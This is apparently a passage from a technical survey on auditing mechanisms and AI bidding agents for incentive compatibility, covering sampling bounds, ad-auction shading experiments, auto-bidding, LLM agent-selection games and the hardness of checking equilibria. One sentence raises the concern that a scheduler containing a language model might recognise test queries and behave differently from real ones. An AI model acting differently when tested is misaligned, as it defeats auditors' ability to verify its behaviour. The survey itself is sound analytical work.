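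Finding a single hidden violation still takes exponentially many queries. With one violation in the scheduler, ε would be $1/11^{20}$, and the formula would give more queries than there are profiles.

### Testing the payments too

A mechanism can pass this test and still reward lying, because the test does not check payments. For example, a first-price auction passes because raising a bid never causes the bidder to lose the item.

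Milionis and Pires therefore also test allocation and payments together. In the example above, where urgencies are whole numbers, an honest scheduler can charge between 3 and 4 credits for the first hour and between 7 and 8 for each of the next two. One of their testers picks an agent, fixes the other reports, and uses binary search to find the reports at which the agent's hours increase. It then calculates the price per hour at each increase and rejects the scheduler if any price is outside the allowed range. Otherwise, it can write out a complete honest price list for that agent, which it compares with what the scheduler does at randomly drawn reports.

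If no agent can get more than $d$ hours, this tester needs

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}\Big(\min\{m,\, d\log m\} + \log\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)$$

queries. For the scheduler with $d = 10$, that is about 530,000 before constants, or 80 times as many as for the allocation alone.

Milionis and Pires describe another tester whose query count grows more slowly as the lists of possible reports and hours get longer. The auditor has to try every possible allocation along a line and solve a linear program for each. For the scheduler, a single check would require solving $11^{11}$, or about 285 billion, linear programs. The query formula gives 950,000 queries, which is no saving at this size. Milionis and Pires leave open whether a tester can have both a short running time and the lower query count.

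### Estimating the average gain from lying

A mechanism's distance from incentive compatibility does not determine how much an agent can gain by lying. Suppose a scheduler's payments are all wrong by up to a thousandth of a credit. It may be far from incentive compatible, because most of the payments would have to change, but these errors let no agent gain more than two thousandths of a credit by lying. Another scheduler might mistakenly pay an agent a million credits at a single profile. Its distance is close to zero, because changing that one payment would make it incentive compatible.

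Balcan and colleagues estimate the gain itself. Their method requires the auditor to know what each outcome is worth to each type of agent, and to have $N$ samples of the other agents' true types. For a true type $\theta_i$ and a lie $\hat\theta_i$, the auditor computes the average gain over the samples,

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[u_i\big(\theta_i, \hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^{(j)}\big) - u_i\big(\theta_i, \theta_i, \theta_{-i}^{(j)}\big)\Big],$$

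and then takes the largest such average over all agents, types and lies. This estimates the smallest ε for which the mechanism is ε-incentive compatible on average over the others' types, whatever the agent's own type is. Balcan and colleagues do not try to estimate the largest gain at any single profile, because samples cannot reveal the worst case.

If a type can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many pairs of types and lies to try. The auditor can try only the pairs on a finite grid, but might miss a lie between the grid points that raises an agent's payoff substantially. This problem is minor when payoffs change smoothly with the report, but in an auction, a bidder's payoff jumps when its bid passes the highest rival bid.

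Testing only a grid of bids can miss a profitable lie, as an example from Balcan and colleagues shows. A bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 1, so bidding honestly earns it nothing. The auditor tries bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the rival's bids in four samples were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best bid on the grid is 0.5, which wins half the time and gains 0.25 on average. The best possible bid, just above 0.4 or 0.6, gains about 0.3, so the grid underestimates the gain by only about 0.05. But if all four rival bids were between 0.775 and 0.85, the only winning bid on the grid is 1, which gains nothing, so the auditor measures no gain from lying. A bid just above 0.85 would have gained almost 0.15.

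The grid therefore works well if the jumps are spread out. Balcan and colleagues call the payoff functions $(w, k)$-*dispersed* if at most $k$ of the $N$ functions jump within a distance $w$ of any given point. Moving a type or a lie to a grid point no more than $w$ away then crosses few jumps. If payoffs change at a rate of at most $L$ between jumps, using the grid adds at most $4Lw + 8k/N$ to the ordinary sampling error.

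In a first-price auction of one item, the jumps are at the highest rival bid in each sample. They are dispersed if the agents' types are not too concentrated, which Balcan and colleagues express by requiring that the probability density of each type never exceeds some number $\kappa$. For $n$ bidders, the total error is then

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{n + \kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt N}\right),$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. It may seem odd that a larger $\kappa$, which allows more concentrated types, makes the bound smaller. The reason is that the grid spacing in the proof is proportional to $1/(\kappa\sqrt N)$, so the auditor compensates for concentration with a finer grid. With 10,000 samples and constants ignored, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 10 increases the number of pairs to try for each agent from 10,000 to a million. The effect on the error is small anyway.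 The density of a type between 0 and 1 must reach at least 1 somewhere, so $\kappa^{-1}$ is at most 1, while $n$ may be much larger.

For 20 bidders, $n/\sqrt N$ falls to 0.05 at 160,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For first-price auctions of $\ell$ items in which agents bid on bundles, $(n+1)^{2\ell}\sqrt\ell$ replaces $n$. With 20 bidders and three items, this factor is about 150 million. These are upper bounds on the error, so fewer samples may be enough in practice, but this theorem would not guarantee that.

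### A simpler calculation for the scheduler

The scheduler accepts only 11 different reports, so the auditor can try every lie and doesn't need a grid. With 20 agents, 11 true types per agent and 10 lies per type, the auditor makes 2,200 comparisons.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the gain from a lie lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance that the true average gain exceeds the measured one by more than $t$ to $e^{-Nt^2/2}$. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 2,200 comparisons is at most the sum of the separate chances, which statisticians call a union bound. To keep the total below 5 per cent with $t = 0.05$, the auditor needs

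$$2{,}200\; e^{-N(0.05)^2/2} \le 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad N \ge \frac{2\ln(2{,}200/0.05)}{0.05^2} \approx 8{,}600.$$

If the largest measured gain is 0.02, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no lie gains more than 0.07 on average over the other agents' types.

Each comparison needs 8,600 samples, but the comparisons can share them, because a union bound doesn't require the comparisons to be independent. For each sampled profile, the auditor runs the scheduler once on the profile as it is and once for each of the 10 other reports each agent could make. That makes 201 runs per profile and about 1.7 million in total. An agent's true type changes what the hours are worth to it, but not how many it gets, so the same runs can be used for all 11 true types.

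The number of possible reports has little effect on the sample size, which grows only with the logarithm of that number. With reports from 0 to 100, about 12,200 samples would be enough. The range of payoffs matters much more. If payoffs can range from −1 to 1, for example because agents pay credits, the auditor needs four times as many samples.

This calculation also works for collusion by pairs. Each of the 190 pairs of agents has 121 combinations of true types and 120 joint lies for each combination, which makes about 2.8 million comparisons. The pair's combined gain can range from −2 to 2, so an error of 0.05 requires about 57,000 samples and 1.1 billion runs. This is feasible if the scheduler is fast and the auditor has a copy of it. The number of joint lies and the number of runs both grow exponentially with the size of the group.

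The auditor can reuse the same samples for every true type only if the agents' types are independent. If several agents work for the same client and become busy together, an agent with an urgent job faces different rivals from one with a routine job. The auditor would then need separate samples for each true type.

### How ad buyers test auctions from outside

Companies that buy online advertising bid in auctions whose code they cannot see, and some have tested whether those auctions reward shading. They can start with their own records. In a second-price auction, the price depends on rival bids, so it should rarely be a fixed share of the winner's own bid. NextRoll's *second price auctions* (2018) describes supposedly second-price auctions that often charged the company about 90 per cent of its bid. This pattern is suspicious, but records alone don't show what would have happened if the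 company had bid less.

Google tested this with Poirot, a system that lowered some of the bids Google's buying tool placed for advertisers on other companies' exchanges. Poirot tried different reductions in background experiments and used whichever gave advertisers the largest surplus, meaning the value of the ads minus their cost. In a true second-price auction, the best choice is no reduction.

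The internal documents are exhibits in the US Justice Department's case against Google. Google's *Poirot Stats 4/15-4/19, 5%* (2017) covers an experiment on 5 per cent of traffic over five days. With Poirot on, advertisers' surplus rose by 15.6 per cent on outside exchanges that Google classed as "unclean" and by 0.8 per cent on those it classed as clean. The clean exchanges received 17.4 per cent of the spending on outside exchanges.

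By 2018, many exchanges were labelling each auction as first-price or second-price, and Google's *Poirot v2.0* (2018) compares these labels with the experiments. On AppNexus, the largest outside exchange, cutting bids to 38 per cent of their original level raised surplus by 31 per cent in auctions labelled first-price, while leaving bids unchanged was best in those labelled second-price. Only AppNexus and two other major outside exchanges appeared to run clean second-price auctions under that label.

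These experiments are good evidence that many auctions rewarded shading. But they assume each advertiser's original bid was its true value, which would be wrong for advertisers who were already shading. Google also had a stake in the results, because it ran a competing exchange. Jayaram (2017), in *Poirot to launch 6/19*, reports that this exchange's share of spending through Google's buying tool rose from 43 to 48 per cent after the launch.

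A buyer who experiments with bids pays for every auction it wins, so it matters which bids it tries. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) divides each day's auctions at random into blocks. The buyer bids its true value in one block and a different alternative in each of the others, and sees only how often it wins and what it pays. The algorithm chooses alternatives with a high *upper confidence bound*, which is the average payoff so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, so it tries bids that have done well or that it has rarely used. With more blocks, the buyer tests more bids each day but learns less about each.

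Suppose the buyer knows its value and takes part in $n$ auctions a day for $T$ days, and let $r = (\ln T)/n$. With $K$ possible bids, the error in the measured gain shrinks as

$$O\!\left(\frac{K\,(r + \sqrt{r})}{T}\right).$$

In simulations, the algorithm did better than choosing bids at random. A platform that wants to know the largest gain over all possible values needs more data. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) offers a measure for auctions that someone can simulate, and applies it to data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine. This measure also requires no access to the code.

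If a seller uses past bids to set future reserve prices (the lowest prices it will accept), a buyer can gain by lying over a series of auctions even when truthful bidding is best in each one alone. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) develops tests for this and shows that some obvious experiments fail, such as adding a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose a buyer bids 10 half of the time and 4 otherwise, and the seller sets the reserve price that would earn the most from those bids. A reserve of 10 earns 5 on average and a reserve of 4 earns 4, so the seller chooses 10. If the buyer adds 3 to every bid, a reserve of 13 earns 6.5 and a reserve of 7 earns 7, so the seller chooses 7. The buyer might conclude that bidding higher leads to lower reserves. Multiplying every bid by the same number avoids this, because the best reserve changes in proportion.

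The buyer also has to change its bids across whole groups of auctions, using the same groups the seller uses to set reserves. If the seller sets one reserve per website and the buyer raises a random half of its bids on every site, each reserve reflects both raised and unraised bids. Both halves then face the same reserves, so comparing them is uninformative. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues add in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* that the effect is harder to detect when a seller restricts its reserve prices for other business reasons.

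*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) breaks the problem into two conditions. Truthful bidding must be optimal in each auction on its own, and a truthful bidder's expected future payoff must not depend on its past bids. Together, these conditions make truthful bidding optimal no matter how much the buyer cares about the future. A buyer can test both on the same traffic, even if the seller takes a while to act on past bids.

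### Rare lies, unrealistic inputs and changing rules

Suppose someone has hidden a rule in the scheduler that gives agent 1 ten hours for reporting 0 when agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 report 7, 1, 9 and 4. Making the allocation monotone would require changing about one profile in 161,000, far below ε = 0.01. In each round, the monotonicity tester has at most one chance in 290,000 of picking agent 1 and the right four reports, so 6,600 queries would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the fault. But if the five agents know the combination, they can use the rule every hour, so a profile that is rare among random reports may be common when agents coordinate.

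Averaging can also hide a lie that gains an agent a lot in rare cases. If a lie gains an agent 1 at one in 10,000 of the others' profiles and nothing otherwise, there is a 42 per cent chance that none of the 8,600 samples includes such a profile. Even if a few do, the average gain will be too small to exceed any realistic threshold. If the gain could be as large as 1,000 instead of 1, keeping the error at 0.05 would take a million times as many samples, or 8.6 billion. An auditor who doesn't know the largest possible gain cannot use the Hoeffding calculation.

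The test inputs may also differ from the real ones. The monotonicity tester treats all profiles as equally likely, so 15 or more agents would report 10 in about two of every trillion random profiles. On a cluster where everyone has the same Friday deadline, this might happen every week. Milionis and Pires address this mismatch in their payment tests by measuring distance under the actual distribution of reports. The auditor then must be able to draw one agent's report given the other 19, which is easy only if agents report independently.

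An auditor cannot safely substitute past reports for true types, because agents may already have been exaggerating. If they were, applying the Hoeffding calculation to those reports estimates what one agent could gain while the others keep exaggerating. That estimate is useful, but it does not show whether honesty would be optimal if the others were honest.

Finally, the mechanism may change during the test. Feng and colleagues assume that every auction comes from the same fixed distribution, but this can fail. According to Google, exchanges changed their pricing after the first launch of Poirot, so measurements from before the launch no longer described them. At one run per second, the 1.7 million runs for the scheduler would take 20 days, so an operator that updates the scheduler every week would never finish testing one version before replacing it.

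The auditor can ask for a frozen copy, or repeat some earlier queries to see whether the answers have changed. If the scheduler is deterministic and an update alters the outcome at 1 per cent of profiles, repeating 300 random queries reveals the change with 95 per cent probability. This does not help if the scheduler treats test queries differently from real ones, a particular concern when it contains a language model that may recognise a test.

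## When separately certified parts are combined

Owners can sometimes gain by lying to their own bidding agents, even when an auditor has separate proofs that the auction is incentive compatible and that each agent makes the best bids for whatever goal its owner sets. The first proof holds the other bids fixed, and the second shows only that the agent responds well to them. Neither covers what happens when an owner's instruction changes its agent's bids and the other agents then change theirs.

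### A truthful auction with correct agents

Online advertisers often give a bidding agent a budget or a target, such as the most they will pay per sale on average. The agent then bids in a separate auction for each search query next to which an ad can appear. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask whether an advertiser can gain by misreporting these limits. In one of their examples, two advertisers compete in second-price auctions for three queries. Reading the values as expected sales and the targets as dollars gives:

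| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | True target per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $0.60 |
| Advertiser 2 | 10 | 13 | 100 | $0.70 |

Each agent tries to win as many sales as it can without exceeding its target. Its best policy here is to bid the same amount per expected sale on every query. That amount can be above the target, because the winner pays only the rival's bid. Advertiser 2 reports its true target, and advertiser 1 considers claiming $0.40:

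| | Advertiser 1 reports $0.60 | Advertiser 1 reports $0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1's bid per expected sale | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| Advertiser 2's bid per expected sale | $2.38 | $1.20 |
| Queries advertiser 1 wins | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Its sales | 40 | 70 |
| Its total cost | $23.80 | $27.60 |

By lying, advertiser 1 gets 30 more sales and pays about $0.39 for each, well within its true target. Both agents bid correctly in both columns. In the first column, advertiser 1 would pay $54.74 for 70 sales, or $0.78 each, if it added query 2. In the second, advertiser 2 would pay $80 for 113 sales if it added query 2, just over its limit of $79.10.

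The lie works because it makes the first division of the queries unstable. With a target of $0.40, advertiser 1 can afford query 1 only if its rival bids at most $1.60 per sale. For the rival to win query 2 with such a bid, advertiser 1 would have to bid less than $0.70 per sale. All three queries would then cost the rival less than $63. The rival can afford up to $86.10, so its agent would raise its bids and win query 1 as well.

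The gain from lying depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. The bids in the second column are also an equilibrium when advertiser 1 reports truthfully. Both reports also allow an equilibrium in which advertiser 1 bids $0.60 per sale, its rival bids $3, and the rival wins everything. Advertiser 1 can therefore get 0, 40 or 70 sales if it reports truthfully, and 0 or 70 if it lies.

Alimohammadi and colleagues' definition of incentive compatibility requires the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of any lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider this too strict and propose comparing the worst results of honesty and lying, or the best results of each. In the example, both comparisons are ties. Liaw and Zhu prove that second-price auctions pass both tests when advertisers report targets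 and the agents may bid any amount on each query. If each agent must bid the same amount per sale on every query, their proof covers the case of two advertisers.

An advertiser that always expects the worst outcome, or always expects the best, therefore has no reason to understate its target. But an advertiser that tries both reports does have a reason if its sales rise from 40 to 70 when it understates. An auditor who relies on the weaker tests should also run the agents to see which equilibrium they reach.

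### Which auctions fail

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that first-price and second-price auctions both fail the strict definition, for budgets as well as targets. They prove the same of every auction, randomised or not, that is truthful for ordinary profit-maximising bidders and meets three conditions: it always sells the slot, it treats bidders alike, and multiplying all bids by the same number doesn't change any bidder's chance of winning.

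A first-price auction passes if every agent must bid uniformly, which means bidding the same multiple of its advertiser's value on every query. There is only one equilibrium in that case, and in it every agent's multiple is as high as the limits allow. If one advertiser reports a higher limit, the old bids are still affordable, so no bid falls. The other advertisers face the same or higher prices and cannot win more queries, so an advertiser never wins more by reporting a limit below its true one.

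This result depends on restricting the agents to uniform bidding, as well as on restricting the auction. Uniform bidding is not the best policy in a first-price auction, so an advertiser might gain by using an agent that bids non-uniformly. Alimohammadi and colleagues also warn that an advertiser could split its campaign into several with different limits, so that the campaign as a whole would not bid uniformly even though each part did.

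With two advertisers, budgets $B_1$ and $B_2$, and a very large number of small queries, the auditor can check a particular market by examining one curve. Let $z$ be the ratio of advertiser 1's value for a query to advertiser 2's, and let $f(z)$ describe how advertiser 2's total value is spread over these ratios. Advertiser 1 wins the queries with ratios above a cut-off $r$ that satisfies

$$\frac{r\int_r^\infty f(z)\,dz}{\int_0^r z f(z)\,dz} = \frac{B_1}{B_2}.$$

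If the left side always falls as $r$ rises, a larger budget lowers the cut-off and the advertiser wins more queries, so understating the budget does not help. If the left side rises over some range, the advertiser can win more queries by reporting a smaller budget. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that this cannot happen under certain conditions on how closely the two advertisers' values align, and they infer that advertisers have less reason to lie when competition is intense on every query.

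For larger markets, even approximating an equilibrium of uniform bids in second-price auctions has been proved PPAD-complete. So checking the combination can be intractable even though the auction alone can be proved truthful in a few lines.

### Owners of learning agents

The advertisers' agents had the unusual goal of maximising sales instead of profit, but owners can also gain by lying to agents that maximise profit. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies owners who each report private information, such as a production cost, to a low-regret agent that learns by repetition.

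In one example, agents for two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 0.5 to make. If both owners report this cost truthfully, each agent's average output approaches 1/6 and earns its owner 1/36, or about 0.028. If one owner instead claims a cost of 0.375, its agent produces 0.25, the rival's agent cuts output to 0.125, and the lying owner's profit rises to about 0.031. When both owners lie, and each lie is the best response to the other, both claim a cost of 0.4 and earn only 0.02.

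Low regret does not prevent this, because regret is calculated with the rival's output held fixed, and the lie works by changing that output. Learning agents can also reverse the usual auction results. Kolumbus and Nisan report that owners of low-regret agents prefer to report their values truthfully in first-price auctions, but can gain by misreporting them in second-price auctions.

### A guarantee for the agent and auction together

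A certificate can cover an agent and an auction together. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) design an agent for a buyer whose value, between 0 and 1, is redrawn at random for each of $T$ auctions. The agent keeps a threshold for each possible bid and makes the highest bid whose threshold is below the reported value. After each auction, it learns the lowest bid that would have won, lowers the threshold for that bid, and raises the thresholds for all higher bids.

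Let $K$ be the number of possible bids above zero and $\bar f$ an upper limit on the probability density of the buyer's value. Whatever rule the buyer uses to misreport its values, its total expected gain over all $T$ auctions is at most

$$8K\sqrt{\bar f\,T}.$$

This total grows with $\sqrt T$, so the average gain per auction shrinks towards zero. With ten possible bids and $\bar f = 1$, the average gain is at most 0.8 after 10,000 auctions, a limit that is almost useless when no value exceeds 1. The limit falls to 0.08 after a million auctions and 0.008 after a hundred million.

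Many standard learning methods give no such guarantee. Suppose the possible bids are 0, 1/8 and 1/4, and the seller's minimum price is 1/4 in the first half of the auctions and 1/8 in the second. If a buyer with value 0.8 reports it truthfully, an agent using exponential weights mostly bids 1/4 until the end, because that bid earned so much in the first half. If the buyer reports 0.26 instead, winning at 1/4 appears to earn almost nothing, so the agent switches to 1/8 soon after the price drops. This lie raises the buyer's average profit from 0.55 to about 0.61, however long the series lasts. In Kumar and colleagues' method, all values share the same thresholds, so the agent quickly starts bidding 1/8 for high values too.

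A first-price auction rewards bidding below one's true value, but an owner who uses this agent can report its true value and let the agent lower the bid. The limit on the owner's gain holds for every sequence of competing bids, so the auditor doesn't have to find an equilibrium or know how the rivals' agents work.

However, the theorem compares honesty and lying against the *same* sequence of competing bids. Rivals may adapt, but the comparison leaves out anything the owner could gain by making them adapt differently. The lies to the advertising and production agents worked in this way. An auditor who expects rivals to respond would need a further check.

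### Choosing which agent to deploy

An owner can also gain by changing the agent itself. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) paired ten open-weight language models with one another in five games. In Chicken, where each player can dare or give way and both do badly if both dare, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A test of one model may therefore reveal little about another, even one from the same family.

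The choice of model also affected performance. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, average scores out of 100 ranged from 7.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Granite model to 48.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama models competed aggressively, while most Granite models held back output. An owner who wanted profit would have picked Llama, and the firms' customers might have preferred it too, since holding back output keeps prices high.

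Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of agent as a game between owners. In their example, two owners bargain over a contract through agents. Each picks a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and owner 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell lists owner 1's payoff, then owner 2's:

| | Owner 1: strong | Owner 1: cheap |
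|---|---|---|
| Owner 2: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Owner 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Owner 2: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Owner 2: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Owner 1 always does better with the cheap model, and owner 2 with the cheap model and the tool, so each ends up with 3.90. Both would do better with two strong models and no tool. But from there, owner 1 could gain 0.93 by switching to the cheap model, and owner 2 would lose 1.99. The tool adds about 0.24 to the value of the contract and costs 0.91 to run, so owner 2 benefits from it only by getting a larger share. No agent has to lie or break a rule for this to happen, so checking each agent's honesty would not detect the problem.

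### How far mediation helps

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator, such as the platform, that influences which agents owners deploy. It could restrict the options, offer payments, recommend combinations of agents, or choose what information to reveal. If it bans the tool in the example, both owners choose the cheap model and the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But owner 2's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, which gives that owner a reason to evade the ban.

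A small payment would work better here. If the mediator paid 0.06 to owner 2 for not using the tool, owner 2 would get 3.91 and owner 1 would get 4.62, so both would be better off than before. To get both owners to use strong models without the tool, the mediator would have to pay more than 1.74 in total, for a combined gain of only 0.34. The mediator has to know the payoffs to tell these cases apart, and owners might misreport them.

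Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their idea to bargaining data from 13 language models, all now old. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the total payoff in equilibrium by about 11 per cent. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well created another equilibrium, whose total was lower than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to owners who complied, raised the total by about 30 per cent, or 20 per cent after subtracting the vouchers. These gains were calculated from average payoffs, and nobody has tested whether real owners would respond this way.

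A mediator that reacts to the available agents can itself be manipulated. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses the same data to simulate a regulator that picks the fairest market rules after each model release. In one case, two parties earned 0.49 and 0.50. The first then released a model that it would have used under the existing rules, which lowered those rules' fairness score from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator switched to rules that scored 0.990. Neither party used the new model under these rules, but the first now earned 0.52 and the second 0.46.

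Shapira and colleagues call this a "poisoned apple". In their simulation, such cases made up 25.0 per cent of the releases that helped one party and hurt the other when the regulator could only change the rules of bargaining, and 40.6 per cent when it could also ban one model. This shows that a power to ban agents can make manipulation more common. The simulation assumes that the regulator always finds the best rules and that the parties reach equilibrium, so it does not show how often manipulation would occur in a real market.

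Mediation can also conflict with the auditor's purpose. A mediator that maximises the owners' total payoff might steer two sellers towards agents that collude to keep prices high, unless its objective also counts the customers who pay those prices.

### Checking every choice

To audit a combined system, the auditor can start by listing every point at which someone chooses a report, an objective or an agent. For the 20-agent scheduler, the list would include:

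- what each owner tells its agent about the job's urgency and how many credits it may spend;
- what the agent reports to the scheduler;
- which model, prompt and tools the owner gives the agent, and how many agents it enters;
- how the operator changes the rules after seeing which agents are in use.

The auditor then checks each choice:

1. Change one party's choice and keep the other parties' instructions and agents the same, but let all the agents adjust their behaviour.
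2. Calculate that party's payoff from its true interests, such as the job's true urgency, and not from what it told its agent.
3. Repeat from several starting points, because the agents may reach different equilibria.
4. List what any existing certificate assumes about the rest of the system, such as uniform bidding, and confirm that it holds.

The auditor also has to check combined changes of agent and instructions, because an owner might gain only by changing both. Suppose each of the 20 owners can choose among ten agents and claim any of 11 urgencies. Each owner then has 109 alternatives to keeping its current agent and claiming its true urgency, or 2,180 for all the owners. In Mammadli and colleagues' two-player games, about 150 repetitions detected most of the differences between models that more repetitions would have revealed. At 150 repetitions per alternative, the auditor would need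 about 327,000 runs for one profile of true urgencies. Those runs would test departures only from the current combination of agents, which is one of $10^{20}$ the owners could deploy.

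## Checking whether a harmful equilibrium exists

Running the agents from several starting points shows which equilibria they reach, but it doesn't rule out others. An auditor may want to know whether *any* Nash equilibrium includes a certain lie or gives the agents collusive profits. A full payoff table made honesty checks easy, but this problem can be hard even with one, because agents may randomise, mixing their actions in infinitely many possible proportions.

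### A game that hides a formula

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to decide whether some equilibrium ever uses a given action. This holds even for two agents with identical roles. Their reduction turns a logical formula with $n$ variables into a game in which each agent can claim a value for one variable, challenge a variable, challenge a clause of the formula, or play safe. An agent's payoff depends on the two actions as follows:

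| Agent's action | Opponent claims a value | Opponent challenges | Opponent plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a value | 1, or −2 if the claims contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| Challenge a variable | 2, or $2-n$ if the claim is about that variable | −2 | −2 |
| Challenge a clause | 2, or $2-n$ if the claim makes the clause true | −2 | −2 |
| Play safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier formula $(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land \lnot y$ is true only if $x$ is true, $y$ is false and $z$ is true. If each agent picks one of those three claims at random, they never contradict each other, so both get 1. An agent that challenged a variable would lose 1 a third of the time and gain 2 otherwise, which also averages 1. Challenging a clause averages at most 1, because at least one of the three claims makes each clause true. Playing safe gives 1, and contradicting one of the claims averages 0.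 No deviation raises an agent's average payoff, so this is an equilibrium.

Adding the clause $(\lnot x \lor \lnot z)$ makes the formula impossible to satisfy. None of the three claims makes the new clause true, so an agent could earn 2 by challenging it, and the equilibrium disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, both agents play safe and get 0.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that these games have no other equilibria. If an agent expects less than 1 when its opponent isn't playing safe, it would do better to play safe. Without safe play, the two payoffs never add up to more than 2, and any challenge brings the total below 2, so equilibrium play never includes challenges. The option to challenge still constrains the agents' claims, because an agent gains by challenging any variable that its opponent makes claims about less than $1/n$ of the time, or any clause that its opponent's claims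 leave false.

Let the claim "$z$ is true" stand for the lie that worries the auditor, where $z$ is a variable that must be true for the formula to be true. We can add such a variable to any formula, with a clause that requires it to be true. Some equilibrium then includes the lie exactly when the formula can be true, so a fast check for lies in equilibrium would also decide satisfiability. The same games can be used to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium avoids a given action, whether there is more than one equilibrium, and whether some equilibrium gives the agents at least a certain total payoff.

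A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses produces a game with 1,901 actions per agent, so its table has about 3.6 million cells. If the agents could not randomise, a laptop could check every cell almost immediately.

With two agents, the two strategies are a short certificate that a harmful equilibrium exists. No short certificate is known for showing that none exists, which is what an operator would like to show. With three or more agents, even writing down an equilibrium can be awkward, because its probabilities may be irrational. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2026) studies equilibria in which every agent sometimes uses each of its best actions. An auditor might prefer these because any agent that switched to an unused action would lower its payoff. For three or more agents, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is as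 hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

Many actions in the game have a payoff of exactly 1, but the hardness does not depend on these ties. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) observes that tiny changes to the payoffs remove them, and that the reduction can be adapted so that detecting a second equilibrium remains NP-hard. Checking equilibria can also be hard when each agent has only two actions. In *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games*, Greco and Scarcello (2012) consider many such agents, each with payoffs that depend only on a few neighbours. It is still NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium meets a single condition on one agent, such as "agent 7 always exaggerates".

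### Settling for approximate equilibria

An auditor might accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that lies one time in a hundred loses at most 0.01 by doing so, however bad the lie is for it. When ε is 0.01, finding a lie in an approximate equilibrium therefore shows little about whether the system rewards lying. It is better to ask about payoffs, or to require that every action an agent uses has a payoff within ε of its best action's.

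Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, study ten such questions for two agents with $n$ actions each. One is whether some approximate equilibrium has a low total payoff, and another is whether an agent can stick to a given set of actions. A known algorithm answers such questions in time

$$n^{O(\log n/\epsilon^2)}.$$

The algorithm works because every exact equilibrium has an approximate equilibrium with similar payoffs, in which each agent picks at random from a list of about $\log n/\epsilon^2$ actions, where $n$ is the number of actions available. The algorithm tries all such lists. With 1,000 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each list has about 690 entries, ignoring constants, and there are more than $10^{2000}$ lists to try. Trying them all is infeasible, although theorists classify the running time as quasi-polynomial and often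 consider that nearly tractable.

Deligkas and colleagues proved that, for every ε below 1/8, no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Their reduction implies that a polynomial-time algorithm for these questions would solve satisfiability with $m$ variables in roughly $2^{\sqrt m}$ steps.

Simple learning rules reach coarse correlated equilibria quickly, but *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game with a succinct representation has one whose total payoff is higher than that of the worst such equilibrium. When sellers might be colluding, a high total payoff to them is the harm, so an auditor could not efficiently tell whether the agents have anything to gain by coordinating on a different equilibrium.

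Barman and Ligett's proof starts with a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether the agents' payoffs can add up to some target. Suppose there are four agents and the target is 8. The proof builds a new game that splits the total of each original outcome equally among the agents and gives every agent an extra fallback action. An agent that falls back alone gets 2 and the others get 0. If several fall back, each of them gets 1 and the rest get 0. Everyone falling back is an equilibrium with a total of 4, and no equilibrium has a lower total. If some original outcome reaches 8, each agent gets 2 there and gains nothing by falling back. If the best outcome totals only 7, each agent gets at most 1.75 and would rather fall back alone for 2. Correlating the agents' actions does not remove this incentive, so an equilibrium with a total above 4 exists only if the target can be reached. The problem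 remains hard for approximate equilibria.

### Games written as formulas or programs

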